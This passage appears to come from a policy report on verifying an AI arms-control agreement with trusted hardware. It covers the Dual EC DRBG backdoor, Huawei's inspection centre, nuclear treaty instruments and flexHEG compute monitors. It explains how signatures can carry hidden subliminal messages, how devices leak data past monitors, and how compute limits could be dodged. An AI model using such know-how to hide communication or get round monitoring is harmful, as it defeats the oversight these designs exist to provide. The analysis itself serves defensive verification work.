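Now suppose that whoever chose the points knows a number d for which P = dQ. That is easy to arrange by choosing one point as a multiple of the other. This person sees one output and tries all 65,536 possibilities for the missing 16 bits, which gives a short list of candidates for the point sQ. Multiplying the right candidate by d gives

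d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP

The horizontal coordinate of sP is the generator's next secret number. The next output shows which candidate was right, and from then on the holder of d can predict everything the generator produces. An outsider who sees the same outputs, P and Q couldn't use this backdoor, because finding d means solving the problem that nobody knows how to solve.

NIST could have removed the doubt by deriving Q from a hash of some public text, since nobody would then know d. The standard explained how users could generate their own points, but a product needed the published points to get the relevant US government certification. Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed out the possible backdoor at a conference in 2007. They could not show that anyone knew d, and NIST kept the standard for another six years.

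Citing documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, the New York Times reported in September 2013 that the agency had worked to put weaknesses into encryption standards and had taken control of writing the standard for Dual EC DRBG, a random number generator. Within days NIST, the US standards agency, advised people to stop using it. NIST dropped the generator from its draft guidance in 2014 and from the final version in 2015. Reuters reported in December 2013 that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million to make the generator the default in a widely used product. RSA denied that it had knowingly weakened its products.

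*Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves* (Cook, 2026) states as fact that the NSA inserted a backdoor in the Dual_EC_DRBG random number generator. That is very probably right, though nobody outside the agency has ever produced d, the secret number needed to use the backdoor. Because the design was published, outsiders found the danger within about a year, which the buyers of Crypto AG's machines never managed, but NIST acted only after a leak. Open designs for verification equipment would give both sides the same chance to spot a suspicious choice, but the designers would need to explain the constants as well as the circuits.

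The equipment maker Juniper Networks used Dual EC DRBG in its firewalls with a value of Q that it had chosen itself. In 2012 intruders got into its code and replaced that Q with another, and Juniper did not disclose the tampering until late 2015. Researchers who studied the firewalls found that whoever knew the matching secret for the new Q could have decrypted customers' private connections. The intruders had to change only one constant because the firewalls already used Dual EC. If the United States built a backdoor into treaty equipment, China or a third state outside the agreement might similarly take it over.

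Random numbers matter to most of the checks proposed for AI chips. If a chip's random number generator were rigged, the chip's maker would know any new keys the owner created, even if both sides watched the owner follow the correct procedure. Each side could guard against this by adding its own random numbers, provided the chip actually mixed them in.

### The elliptic-curve seeds

The NSA also supplied numbers for the elliptic curves that NIST published in 2000 for digital signatures. Each curve came with a seed, an arbitrary number that the designers ran through a hash function to fix part of the curve's formula. The agency did not say where the seeds came from. The hash prevented anyone from choosing a weak curve first and then finding a seed to match, but the NSA could still have tried a huge number of seeds and kept one that gave a curve only the agency knew how to break.

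The usual story was that Jerry Solinas, an NSA mathematician, had made them in 1997 by hashing a joke sentence that he later forgot. He died in 2023. That year the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda offered $12,288 for finding the sentence, or three times as much if the winner gave it to charity.

On 16 October 2026, Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) explained how the seeds were made, which the company's researchers had worked out with its model Claude. The seeds came from an ordinary random-number program that somebody had started with the time on the computer's clock. Valsorda wrote his own version of the program and got the same seeds, as he describes in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (2026). The seed for P-256, a very widely used curve, came from a clock reading of 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997. It was the second seed from that reading to give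 a valid curve.

This left the NSA very little room to make a hidden choice. The agency made the seeds within a two-year period, which contains about 63 million seconds. Valsorda generously assumes that it could have picked any of the first 16 suitable curves for each second, which gives about a billion possibilities, or 30 bits of freedom. The NSA could expect to find a weak curve among them only if it knew of a secret flaw affecting at least one curve in a billion. More than 25 years of research has not revealed such a flaw. The new result also rules out a method described by two critics of the curves, Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange, in which an attacker exploits 70 bits of freedom, or about a thousand billion billion possibilities.

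The program produces about twice as many valid seeds as the NSA published, and nobody yet knows why the agency skipped the others. Valsorda suspects a bug or some quirk of the program, and he meant his allowance of 16 curves to cover it.

Most specialists had trusted the curves. Even so, Valsorda says the speculation harmed confidence in sound systems, and *A Good Day for Cryptography* (Robinson, 2026), written for the non-profit group that received the reward, makes the same point. The suspicion was reasonable, since the NSA had also supplied the points for Dual EC DRBG. The agency could have avoided almost all of this suspicion by recording its method in a few lines in 1997. By the time people took an interest, one of the engineers had died and the other could not remember.

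An AI agreement would contain many such choices, from the constants in its encryption to the list of chips that inspectors pick for testing. The parties can make them jointly with cryptographic commitments. Each side chooses a random number and sends the other a commitment to it. Once both commitments have arrived, the sides reveal their numbers and hash them together to get the constant. If either side chose honestly at random, the other cannot steer the result. A side that disliked the other's number could refuse to reveal its own and ask to start again, but the refusal would be obvious. The method costs almost nothing and leaves a record that officials can check 30 years later.

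### Huawei's evaluation centre in Britain

In the dispute over Huawei, China was the supplier state and Britain, a close American ally, was the customer. British telecoms companies began using Huawei's equipment in their networks in the 2000s. In 2010 Huawei and the British government agreed to set up the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC), where staff with British security clearance would examine the company's products. According to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board Annual Report* (2021), the centre is in Banbury, Oxfordshire, and belongs to a company whose indirect parent is Huawei. Huawei therefore paid for the inspection of its own equipment. A board chaired by the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) supervised the work.

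The staff could read Huawei's source code and test its equipment, whereas China's regulator could only ask Nvidia for documents when it alleged backdoors in the H20 chip.

At first the arrangement seemed to work. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2016 Annual Report* (2016) told the government of the centre's assurance that any risks to national security "have been sufficiently mitigated". The board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2018 Annual Report* (2018) offered "only limited assurance" that the risks could be sufficiently mitigated in the long term.

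One reason was that the centre could not match the code it had read to the software in British networks. A program called a compiler turns source code into a binary, the file of instructions that the equipment's processor runs. If Huawei gave the centre clean source code but shipped a binary built from different code, reading the source would prove nothing about the software in the networks.

An inspector can check a shipped binary by compiling the source code again and comparing the results. This works reliably only if the build is repeatable, meaning that the same source always gives exactly the same binary. Otherwise the two files may differ even when everyone is honest, because compilers often insert the date, folder names or other details of the machine they ran on, and the inspector learns nothing from a mismatch. According to the board's account, quoted by the telecoms news site Commsrisk,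 the NCSC wanted every product used in Britain to have repeatable builds and the centre to show routinely that the binaries matched. In 2018 Huawei could not yet support this.

The test would also have to be repeated for every version, because each update replaces the binary. Even after a perfect match, the compiler would still need to be checked. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, showed in 1984 that a compiler can insert a backdoor that appears nowhere in the source code.

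The board also found that Huawei did not sufficiently control security-critical third-party software components, some of which would lose their makers' long-term support in 2020, according to Capacity Media's *UK security report identifies Huawei shortcomings in network systems*.

In its 2019 report, the board found "further significant technical issues" in Huawei's engineering but did not think Chinese state interference had caused them, according to Li and Soo of the South China Morning Post. In its 2020 report, it described a flaw of "national significance" in equipment already in use and said it had seen nothing to give it confidence that Huawei would complete its promised reforms, according to Converge Digest.

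The board's judgement about Chinese interference deserves some trust, because its inspectors knew the products well and had no reason to protect Huawei. It cannot be conclusive, because deliberate flaws can be disguised as mistakes, as the CIA and the BND had required of Crypto's. Whether a flaw was deliberate also matters less than it seems to, since China's intelligence services could exploit an accidental one just as easily if they found it before the British did. After ten years of inspection, Britain knew the faults in Huawei's engineering in detail but still did not know whether the equipment was safe to rely on in a crisis.

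Britain excluded Huawei from its 5G mobile networks after a change in American export rules, not as a direct result of an inspection finding. In January 2020, after years of inspection reports, the government decided that Huawei could supply up to 35 per cent of the less sensitive parts. In May the United States tightened its export rules to stop Huawei from having chips made with American technology. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre concluded that Huawei would have to redesign its products around unfamiliar components, and that British inspectors could no longer be confident of managing the risk. In July the government banned purchases of new Huawei 5G equipment from the end of that year and ordered companies to remove what they had by the end of 2027. American officials had been pressing Britain to exclude Huawei for more than a year, so the technical risk was probably not the only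 reason for the ban.

American export controls could have the same effect on an AI agreement. If they keep forcing Huawei to change the factories, memory or design tools behind its AI chips, American verifiers would have to examine each new version from the beginning. This would make it harder for the United States to trust the Chinese half of the equipment. An agreement could reduce the problem by freezing the design of any device used for verification and choosing devices simple enough to need few updates.

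The centre's experience suggests that the parties should demand repeatable builds before installing anything, because a supplier has much less reason to change its methods once the customer depends on its products. A small monitoring program would also be far easier to rebuild and compare than telephone network software.

### When one side knows of a weakness

A state can also gain privileged access without controlling any supplier if it learns how to break the cryptography that both sides' equipment depends on. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed, so nobody had to plant them.

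The companies promptly told the US government and worked with it on how much to make public and when. They are limiting who can see the findings and keeping their methods secret. They said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

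Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has said which algorithms are weak. Three US agencies announced the discoveries on 2 December and saw no immediate and widespread threat. But in a separate notice that day, the NSA called them "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information", according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that the conflicting warnings unsettled markets. The Rupture Brief notes that the companies also haven't said whether the findings affect elliptic curves, the mathematics behind the signatures whose seeds Anthropic had cleared in October.

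Anthropic had handled an earlier discovery differently. In July, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and on a reduced version of the common cipher AES. Neither attack affected systems in use, so the company could publish without putting anyone at risk. There is a good case for more secrecy when the weak algorithm protects real systems, because publication would help criminals before the systems' owners had replaced the algorithm. But the secrecy leaves the American government knowing something about the world's cryptography that the Chinese government, as far as anyone has said, does not.

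Neither the companies nor the government has discussed what this means for arms control, so its effect on verification can only be inferred. The worst case would be a practical way to calculate a private key from the public one. The United States could then forge signatures from any chip that used the weak algorithm, including Huawei's as well as Nvidia's, and China could no longer protect itself by building its own chips. If the weakness affected hash functions instead, a prover might be able to commit to one set of records and later reveal a different set.

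Secrets would be at risk too. Someone who recorded the encrypted weights and test questions on their way to a protected chip could read them years after the test if they knew of a weakness in the encryption.

China would not need proof of any of this to lose confidence. It knows that weaknesses exist and that Washington has the details, but it does not know which algorithms to avoid. It would probably reject older methods entirely. It might also hesitate to adopt the replacements, because the NSA, the agency behind Dual EC DRBG, is urging everyone to use them. This suspicion would be weaker than the one about Dual EC, because cryptographers from many countries designed and attacked the new standards in public. But doubts about the curve seeds have lasted for decades without much evidence.

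The United States would have similar reasons to worry. The companies pointed out that other countries have laboratories too, and a Chinese laboratory that found a weakness might tell only its own government. Each side would have to assume that the other could know of a weakness it hadn't found itself.

The parties could reduce the danger by requiring two signatures on every report, from algorithms that depend on different mathematics. If each side thought there was a 10 per cent chance that the other could secretly break each algorithm, and the two chances were independent, the chance that the other could forge a report would fall to 1 per cent. But an AI model that can break one algorithm is more likely to break the other, so the chances may well not be independent. If a rival that had broken the first algorithm had a 50 per cent chance of having broken the second, the chance would be 5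 per cent. Replacing the keys often would also help against an attack that needs weeks of computing for each key, but not against a faster one.

A promise to share any weakness found in the agreement's cryptographic algorithms would be harder to rely on. Neither side could check whether the other had kept it, and an intelligence agency would be reluctant to give up a discovery that also let it read other countries' messages. The parties would do better to keep some checks that need no cryptography, such as having inspectors count the chips on site.

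## Nuclear treaty instruments that both sides had to trust

Since the 1970s, engineers have designed monitoring instruments for rival states to share. The United States wanted seismic stations on Soviet soil to detect nuclear tests, and later projects tried to confirm that a container held weapons plutonium without revealing the weapon's design. An AI agreement would need equipment that likewise reports only an agreed fact from inside the other side's territory. The nuclear engineers found good solutions to forged data and fairly good ones to hidden messages. They had much less success in showing that a finished electronic device had no hidden functions.

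### Seismic stations on Soviet soil

Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, took on the problem in the early 1970s. Its stations would help the United States verify that the Soviet Union was complying with a proposed ban on all nuclear tests. The Americans worried that Soviet technicians would replace the record of an explosion with the record of a quiet day. Sandia's Gustavus Simmons recalled in *A Natural Taxonomy for Digital Information Authentication Schemes* that the Soviets had to be able to read every message, because otherwise the United States could have used the stations to send information that the treaty did not allow.

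Protecting the sensors was fairly simple. Engineers would put the seismometers in a steel tube, lower it into a drill hole and fill the hole with concrete. Ross Anderson explains in *Nuclear Command and Control*, a chapter of his security engineering textbook, that this made the assembly so solid that the seismometers would probably register any attempt at tampering. The data was harder to protect once it left the ground.

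In military practice at the time, the sender and receiver shared a secret key and encrypted the whole message, so the Soviets could not have read the data. Giving them the key would have let them read it but also forge it, because anyone who can check a message with a shared key can also write one. The stations needed authentication without secrecy, meaning proof of origin for a message that everyone could read. Simmons thought this was the first application to need it.

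Simmons and two colleagues, Stewart and Stokes, found a compromise in 1972. The station would send its data unencrypted, followed by a short code computed from all the data with a secret key. The Soviets could read the data at once but could not interpret the code until the Americans gave them the key, after the message arrived. They could then recompute the code and confirm that it matched. The Soviets could forge data only by working out the key from earlier messages, and the Americans could hide a message in the code only by finding a key that turned the real data into the code they wanted. Both tasks meant breaking the same cipher, so each side could trust the system for the same reason.

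The Soviets still had to trust each message until they received its key. Using a new key for every short block of data cut the wait to little more than the round-trip time of a satellite link, about half a second for a satellite in geostationary orbit.

Public-key signatures, which became available later in the 1970s, removed the wait. The Soviets could check each message with the public key before letting it leave the country, and the station would erase its private key if anyone tampered with the equipment.

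### Convincing a third party

A signature on a monitoring station's data might satisfy the United States but not convince the United Nations. If the Americans had installed the signing key, they could have forged the record of a Soviet test, so the Soviets could have dismissed a genuine record as a forgery. Anderson adds that a state could also disown a message by saying that the official responsible for the key had defected. One solution was for the station to generate its own keys after both sides had sealed it.

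Sandia considered schemes in which the United States, the Soviet Union and an arbiter each contributed part of a single key. The mathematics worked, but all three would have had to trust the machine that combined the parts. Simmons, who had spent years on the problem, wrote that the obstacle was "trust in equipment as opposed to the logical soundness of the protocol".

In Sandia's eventual design, each party would build its own signing device, with its own secret key, instead of sharing one machine. The data would pass through all the devices in turn, and everyone would hold the public keys needed to check the result. The Americans could not forge a record without the Soviets' and the arbiter's keys. If the Soviets published their own key to escape blame, the other two signatures would still be valid. The parties could use different algorithms. If the Soviets and the arbiter conspired, the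 Americans would still know which records were genuine but might be unable to persuade anyone else.

In a 1988 paper, *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy*, Simmons concluded that each party needed to trust only the part it had contributed. But he assumed that the sensors worked and that cheaters could manipulate only the data. If an altered seismometer had recorded an explosion as a small earthquake, the three signatures would still have authenticated the false data. AI chips have the same weakness, and engineers can't protect them by encasing them in concrete.

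The test-ban work led to working equipment. A 1996 Sandia paper, *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty*, recommended public-key signatures at all critical stations of the international network that listens for nuclear tests. *Data Authentication Demonstration for Radionuclide Stations* confirms that a station must authenticate its data to be certified. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) notes that the network detected all six of North Korea's known tests. The network had an advantage that an AI verifier would lack, because an explosion shakes the ground thousands of kilometres away, where other countries' instruments can record it, while a training run sends out no such signal.

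### How a signature can carry a hidden message

The plan for the seismic stations assumed that a message held no hidden information if the Soviets could read it and saw only the agreed data. Simmons discovered that this assumption was wrong while examining a different American plan, which *The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998) dates to 1978. The United States would move 100 missiles at random among 1,000 silos, so that a Soviet first strike would have to destroy all 1,000. A Soviet-built sensor in each silo would sign a report of "missile" or "no missile", and an American facility would forward the reports to Moscow. The Soviets would learn how many missiles there were but not where they were.

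This time the United States was the prover, and the Soviet Union was supplying the equipment. A few extra bits in each report would have ruined the plan, because n bits can distinguish 2ⁿ places. Ten bits are enough to identify one silo in 1,000. If the 100 "missile" reports had each included a silo number, the Soviets could have cut their list of targets from 1,000 to 100.

Simmons (1985), in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, calls the trick a subliminal channel and explains it with an example. Suppose the sensor secretly has two signing keys, and the same public key verifies signatures from both. The Americans check a report and find the correct message, "missile". The Soviets check which key the sensor used, and so receive one extra bit.

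Some signature schemes have room for much more. In one devised by Taher ElGamal, the signer has a secret key u and picks a new random number r for each message m. There is also a public prime number p and a public base w. The signature consists of two numbers, x and y, which satisfy

x = wʳ (mod p)

m = ux + ry (mod p − 1)

Here "mod p" means the remainder after division by p. A cheat replaces the random r with a secret message. For example, if p = 23, w = 5 and u = 7, the public key is 5⁷ mod 23, or 17. The sensor signs the message 9 using the secret 3 as r, which gives x = 10 and y = 9. The Americans can confirm the signature with public numbers alone, because 5⁹ and 17¹⁰ × 10⁹ both equal 11 mod 23. The Soviets, who know u, can solve the second equation for r and recover the 3.

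A real scheme uses numbers hundreds of digits long, so the hidden message can be about as long as the visible one. The Americans wouldn't notice, because r is supposed to look random and they can't calculate it.

Generating the signing key inside a sealed sensor, so that nobody knows it, would not have stopped the sensor from secretly revealing its silo's number. Anderson describes a method that works without knowledge of the key, using a later American signature standard. The sensor tries random numbers until ten agreed binary digits of the signature match the silo's number. This takes about 1,000 attempts on average, and the accomplice only has to know which digits to read.

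ScienceBlogs' *Revisited the mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol* (2018) reports that other experts had already approved the silo protocol when Sandia saw it. It also says the NSA accepted that the flaw existed in theory but thought it would be easy to prevent in practice. The United States never built the system, which Simmons attributed to cost. One of the blog's readers suspects that the plan concerned a different missile, the MX, though this would not affect the cryptography.

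### Leaving no room for hidden bits

Anderson's remedy is a signature scheme that leaves the signer no choices, such as basic RSA. Each message then has exactly one valid signature, and the prover can confirm with the public key that the device sent that signature. Some newer versions of RSA add a random number, which brings the problem back. The prover also could not rely on a supplier's promise that its device calculates r from the message by a fixed rule. Checking it would require the secret key, because a signature made with any other r would also pass the public test.

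Even with the signature fixed, a device can leak information in other ways. If it can reply at any of 1,024 moments, it can send ten bits by choosing when to reply. To prevent this, the prover can hold each message in a buffer and release it on a fixed schedule.

Detailed data is a harder problem because other information can be hidden in it. A seismic station produced about 100 million bits a day. If each reading took 24 bits, that is roughly 4 million readings, and the last bit of each would be little more than noise. A station rigged to cheat could replace those bits with encrypted intelligence and send out half a megabyte a day under a valid signature. A monitor for AI chips could hide data the same way if it exported raw measurements of power or network traffic, but would have almost no room to do so if it sent only "yes" or "no" at set times.

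The prover may also want to remove sensitive details before the data leaves. *Novel Authentication of Monitoring Data* (2014), from the American laboratory PNNL, describes a device called the Red Box that uses both secret and public keys. The host could review the data and delete parts of it, and the verifier could still confirm that the rest was authentic. The verifier would then need a rule about what the host may delete, because otherwise the host could delete evidence of a violation.

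### Measuring a warhead without revealing it

A state dismantling warheads might agree to prove that a sealed container holds weapons plutonium, but it will not let foreigners take detailed measurements, because these could reveal the weapon's design. An information barrier is meant to solve this by enclosing the detectors and a computer so that the inspector sees only the result, such as a green or red light.

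Between 1996 and 2002 the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, worked on such a device in the Trilateral Initiative. The initiative was meant to let the two states irreversibly place plutonium from weapons under IAEA monitoring while keeping the plutonium's properties secret, according to Shea's *The Trilateral Initiative*. The main instrument, called the AVNG, checked whether plutonium was present and tested its mix of isotopes and its mass, according to *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative*, published by VCDNP, a disarmament research centre in Vienna.

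The device combined two measurements. Plutonium isotopes emit gamma rays at different energies, so measuring these gave the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239, which is low in weapons material. Plutonium-240 also splits spontaneously and releases several neutrons at once, so counting these bursts gave its mass. If a container held 120 grams of plutonium-240, and that was 6 per cent of the plutonium, the total was about 2 kilograms. The computer compared this total with an agreed minimum and turned on a light without displaying the figure.

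A light that shows only whether the mass exceeds a minimum can still reveal the mass if the inspector may change the minimum between tests. If the mass is between 0 and 8 kilograms, the inspector could halve the range with each test and find the mass to within about 8 grams after ten tests. The two sides therefore have to fix the minimum before the first measurement.

The host has to be sure that the device leaks nothing, which specialists call certification, and the inspector has to be sure that the light is accurate, which they call authentication. These tasks conflict. A host will not let a device leave after it has measured a warhead, because its memory might contain secrets, so the inspector can't take it home to check whether the host altered it. If the inspector brings the device, the host will want time alone with it before the measurement, and could use that time to add a switch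 that always turns the light green. Roger Johnston and colleagues at Argonne National Laboratory note that treaty monitoring hardware typically runs unattended, which gives a host further opportunities to tamper with it.

Testing is also a problem because inspectors can check an instrument only with unclassified reference materials, which may be quite unlike what is inside a warhead. A device could work perfectly on every sample and still give a false answer on a real warhead.

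### What the Trilateral Initiative achieved

The United States, Russia and the IAEA all took part in the AVNG's initial design. Smith writes in *AVNG* that the United States paid for the final system and the Russian weapons laboratory VNIIEF built and demonstrated it. Having a Russian laboratory build the device largely solved certification for measurements in Russia, because Russian engineers knew what was inside. It also made authentication harder, because American and IAEA experts would have had to accept a device built by the inspected state's own laboratory.

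American laboratories had shown Russian visitors a similar system in 2000. According to *The Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration*, the Russians chose which sample the Americans should measure a second time, to see whether the answer stayed the same. The Americans also showed that the equipment shut down when someone tried to breach the barrier, and afterwards let the visitors examine it closely. The repeat measurement was a sensible test because the hosts could not know which sample to prepare for. The staged breach was weaker evidence because it tested a break-in the designers had planned for, and a spy would look for one they had overlooked.

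When *Report on the Trilateral Initiative* (Shea, 2001) summed up five years of work, the parties had made no legal commitment. The talks ended in 2002 because political priorities changed in the United States and Russia, and VNIIEF did not demonstrate the finished prototype until 2009. The prototype worked, but it was never tested against a host with a reason to cheat, so nobody knows whether the technical approach would have survived real inspections.

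### What Britain and Norway tried

Britain and Norway began their own project in 2007. Norway has no nuclear weapons, so Britain could not legally tell it anything that would help it build one. The project therefore actually needed the information barrier. The two countries designed the device together, with a gamma-ray detector and lights to show the result.

In a 2009 exercise in Norway, the partners exchanged roles. Norwegian officials played a state dismantling a nuclear weapon, and British officials played inspectors from a country without nuclear weapons. Radioactive cobalt stood in for the plutonium. The exercise was useful for rehearsing the seals, the escorts and the record of who had held each object, but the measurement was much easier than it would have been with plutonium. Cobalt-60 gives off two strong gamma rays that are hard to miss, while plutonium gives off many weaker ones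 that are close together in energy.

The exercise did not solve authentication. The partners were friendly, had built the device together, and had no reason to hide anything in it, but they still lacked a reliable way for an inspector to show that a unit was unaltered after the host had been alone with it. This would be the main difficulty between the United States and China, and joint design would help only with the work that both sides could watch.

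### Joint design and random selection

Joint design means both sides agree on every component and line of code before anyone builds the device. Luke's *AVNG as a Test Case for Cooperative Design* describes the aim as meeting the different requirements of a host and a monitor who might be adversaries. Joint design lets each side object to parts it can't check, such as a memory chip larger than the device needs, but it doesn't show that the finished units match the agreed design.

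Random selection addresses that gap. One side builds several supposedly identical units, and the other picks some to take apart and uses one of the rest. Suppose that 2 of 10 units have a hidden alteration and the inspector dismantles 5 at random. The chance that all 5 come from the 8 honest units is

(8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4) / (10 × 9 × 8 × 7 × 6) = 2/9

or about 22 per cent, so the chance of finding at least one altered unit is about 78 per cent. If the inspector finds nothing, both altered units are among the 5 that remain, and there is a 40 per cent chance that the sides will use one of them. The builder's overall chance of getting an altered unit into use without detection is therefore only about 9 per cent. The table gives the same figures for other numbers of altered units.

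| Altered units out of 10 | Chance that dismantling 5 exposes one | Chance that an altered unit goes into use undetected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10% |
| 2 | 78% | 9% |
| 3 | 92% | 5% |
| 5 | 99.6% | 0.4% |

The builder does best by altering only one unit, and even then is five times as likely to be caught as to succeed. Those odds would deter most governments if being caught would end the treaty.

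These figures hold only if the examiners recognise every alteration they see. If they recognised each altered unit only half the time, the chance of exposing the builder in the example with 2 altered units would fall from 78 to 44 per cent. Random selection also fails if all 10 units have the same flaw, because they would then match each other. The company that made their processors could introduce such a flaw, for example.

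Both sides also need a say in which unit is used. The inspector wants to take units home to look for false answers, and the host wants to dismantle some to look for leaks. They could each take a few and then draw the unit for the measurement by lot. They then have to guard it together until the measurement ends. Inspectors already do something similar under treaties between the United States and Russia. Baker describes a typical procedure in which the host provides some of the inspectors' equipment and checks the rest, and the inspectors then test it against known standards to detect sabotage by the host.

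Other researchers look for tampering without taking the equipment apart. LBNL's *Cybersecurity for Nuclear Arms Control Monitoring and Safeguards Projects* lists a January 2026 paper on finding altered radiation detectors by comparing how different units respond to unusual inputs.

### Processors simple enough to check

A shared flaw is easier to find in a device with fewer parts, so many of the designers tried to remove everything an instrument didn't need. NTI's reading list *Information Protection Information Barriers* includes 2009 Los Alamos work on a "minimum functionality" measuring system and a 2007 paper on a "trusted processor" for information barriers.

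In 2019 the physicists Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser built an information barrier around the 6502, a processor from 1975 that powered the Apple II home computer. It has a few thousand transistors, and enthusiasts have reconstructed its entire circuit from photographs. An H100 has 80 billion transistors, roughly 20 million times as many. The 6502's age also gives some assurance that doesn't depend on inspection, because nobody in 1975 expected it to end up in a warhead detector or had a reason to give it a backdoor for that purpose. Buyers can still find old units from many sources, so it is hard for an intelligence agency to guess which ones an inspector will choose.

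This argument covers only tampering at the original factory. A modern seller could replace the contents of an old-looking package, so each side would still need to open a sample of the chips. Old processors are also suited only to slow jobs. A radiation detector might record a few thousand events a second, which a 6502 can just about handle. One fast network link in an AI data centre carries 400 gigabits a second, so it transmits as much in a quarter of a millisecond as a seismic station did in a day. An old processor could control a seal or count a few alarms, but it could not read that traffic.

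### How far the comparison with AI goes

Baker is cautiously optimistic about applying the nuclear experience to AI chips. He looked at treaties to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, limit arsenals and ban tests, and found no known major failure in the strongest verification system of each type. He argues that the main obstacles to checking AI chips could become no worse than those that nuclear negotiators overcame. This would require secure, affordable ways to verify the hardware without exposing secrets, and a limited system that states could strengthen later.

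Nuclear treaties offer encouraging evidence that secrecy concerns can be managed. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were, which was at least as sensitive as the address of a data centre. Under the New START treaty, the host opened the front of a missile and put a soft cover over the warheads so that inspectors could count them without seeing their design. The cover did the same job as an information barrier, and both sides could see that it was only cloth or plastic.

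Nuclear verification's good record comes largely from simple methods. Baker writes that inspectors relied heavily on looking, counting and measuring with tape, and used radiation detectors and other sensors to find subtler violations. A tape measure has no firmware, and its owner can check it against another one. No treaty has yet depended on an information barrier for warheads, so the record provides little evidence about whether rivals would accept complex electronics in a sensitive place. The nuclear laboratories never finished developing secure methods for verifying hardware, which is Baker's first condition.

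Random selection also works less well for AI chips. To measure a warhead, the two sides need only one instrument that has not been tampered with, and they can discard the rest. A data centre uses every chip that the inspectors leave intact, and one altered chip may be enough to leak secrets. To have a 50% chance of finding one altered chip among 10,000, the inspectors would have to destroy 5,000, worth about $150 million at $30,000 each. Even then, they might not recognise the alteration because the chips are so complex. Taking half of the units apart would be reasonable for a small monitoring device that costs a few hundred dollars.

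Simmons's hidden bits matter for AI too, but the risk depends on the size of the secret. A model with a trillion parameters at 16 bits each takes up 16 trillion bits, and a monitor that leaked 10 bits a day would need more than 4 billion years to send them. Strict limits on output therefore protect model weights far better than they would have protected the missile silos. But a 256-bit encryption key would take only 26 days to leak, and a spy who had already copied the encrypted weights could then decrypt them. A monitoring device should therefore never have access to the keys that protect the prover's models, however little it is allowed to send.

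Baker's advice to begin with a limited system closely follows the nuclear history. The United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's intermediate-range missiles before their long-range ones, and each of the strongest systems grew out of a weaker one. An AI agreement could start with serial numbers, seals and visits to declared data centres, which require little equipment that either side would have to trust. But a weak system can fail before anyone strengthens it. Iraq nearly built a nuclear weapon in a secret programme that used buildings next to the ones IAEA inspectors were visiting, and states gave the agency much wider powers only after the 1991 Gulf War exposed the programme.

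## Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, an open design for chips

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, would put a small monitor with a published design next to every AI chip and seal the two together. Like the nuclear engineers, the designers want the trusted part to be simple enough for both sides to examine. But this monitor has to follow what a modern AI chip is doing, and may also have to stop it. Computer scientist David Dalrymple came up with the idea, and Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency commissioned three reports on it, released in 2025.

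### The processor and its enclosure

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, the overview report (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), calls the monitor a guarantee processor. It would ideally sit on the only route between the AI chip and the outside world, where it could read, encrypt or block any data that passed. Its firmware would contain the rules the parties had agreed on, such as a limit on the computation used to train one model.

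A tamper-resistant enclosure would surround both processors and the AI chip's memory. For example, a fine mesh of wires in its walls might detect drilling, because a break would change the mesh's electrical resistance. The device would then erase its secret keys and, if the parties wanted, destroy the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses. This mechanism would be separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could set it off remotely.

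### One training job

Suppose the United States and China have agreed that nobody may use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, and their chips enforce the limit. A developer wants to use 30,000 chips, each as fast as an H100, for 120 days. The technical report, by Petrie and Aarne (2025), *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describes methods that would handle the job roughly as follows:

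1. The chips turn off and on again, which clears their memory. Each guarantee processor sets its count of operations to zero.
2. The developer declares which chips will exchange data. Their guarantee processors exchange encryption keys, so no other chip can read the traffic.
3. The developer's instructions and data pass through the guarantee processor to the AI chip. The guarantee processor counts the chip's operations and repeats a random sample of its calculations to check the results.
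4. When one chip sends results to another, its guarantee processor attaches a list of every chip that contributed and how many operations each performed. The receiving processor updates its own list.
5. Each guarantee processor adds up its list. Below 10²⁶ operations the job continues, and at the limit the processor blocks it.
6. If the job finishes in time, the device signs a certificate that the model used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. The certificate need not reveal anything else.

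If the chips ran at 40 per cent of their peak speed, this job would reach the limit after about 96 days. If the developer had to describe the whole computation in advance, the device could block the job on the first day. But in many large models, the parts of the network used depend on the incoming data, so a fixed description is not always possible.

The list has to show each chip separately to avoid counting work twice. If chip A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which does 1,000 more and sends it back, a single running total would give 5,000 instead of 3,000. A list covering a million chips would take only about 30 megabytes.

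A developer might also save the half-trained model, start a "new" job and load the model as if it were ordinary data. To limit this, the device could accept large amounts of outside data only if an auditor had inspected the data or had recorded its hash at least three months earlier. Petrie and Aarne calculate that a developer would then need at least 30 months to reach 10²⁷ operations through repeated restarts. The delay would hinder, but not prevent, a race to build a much larger model.

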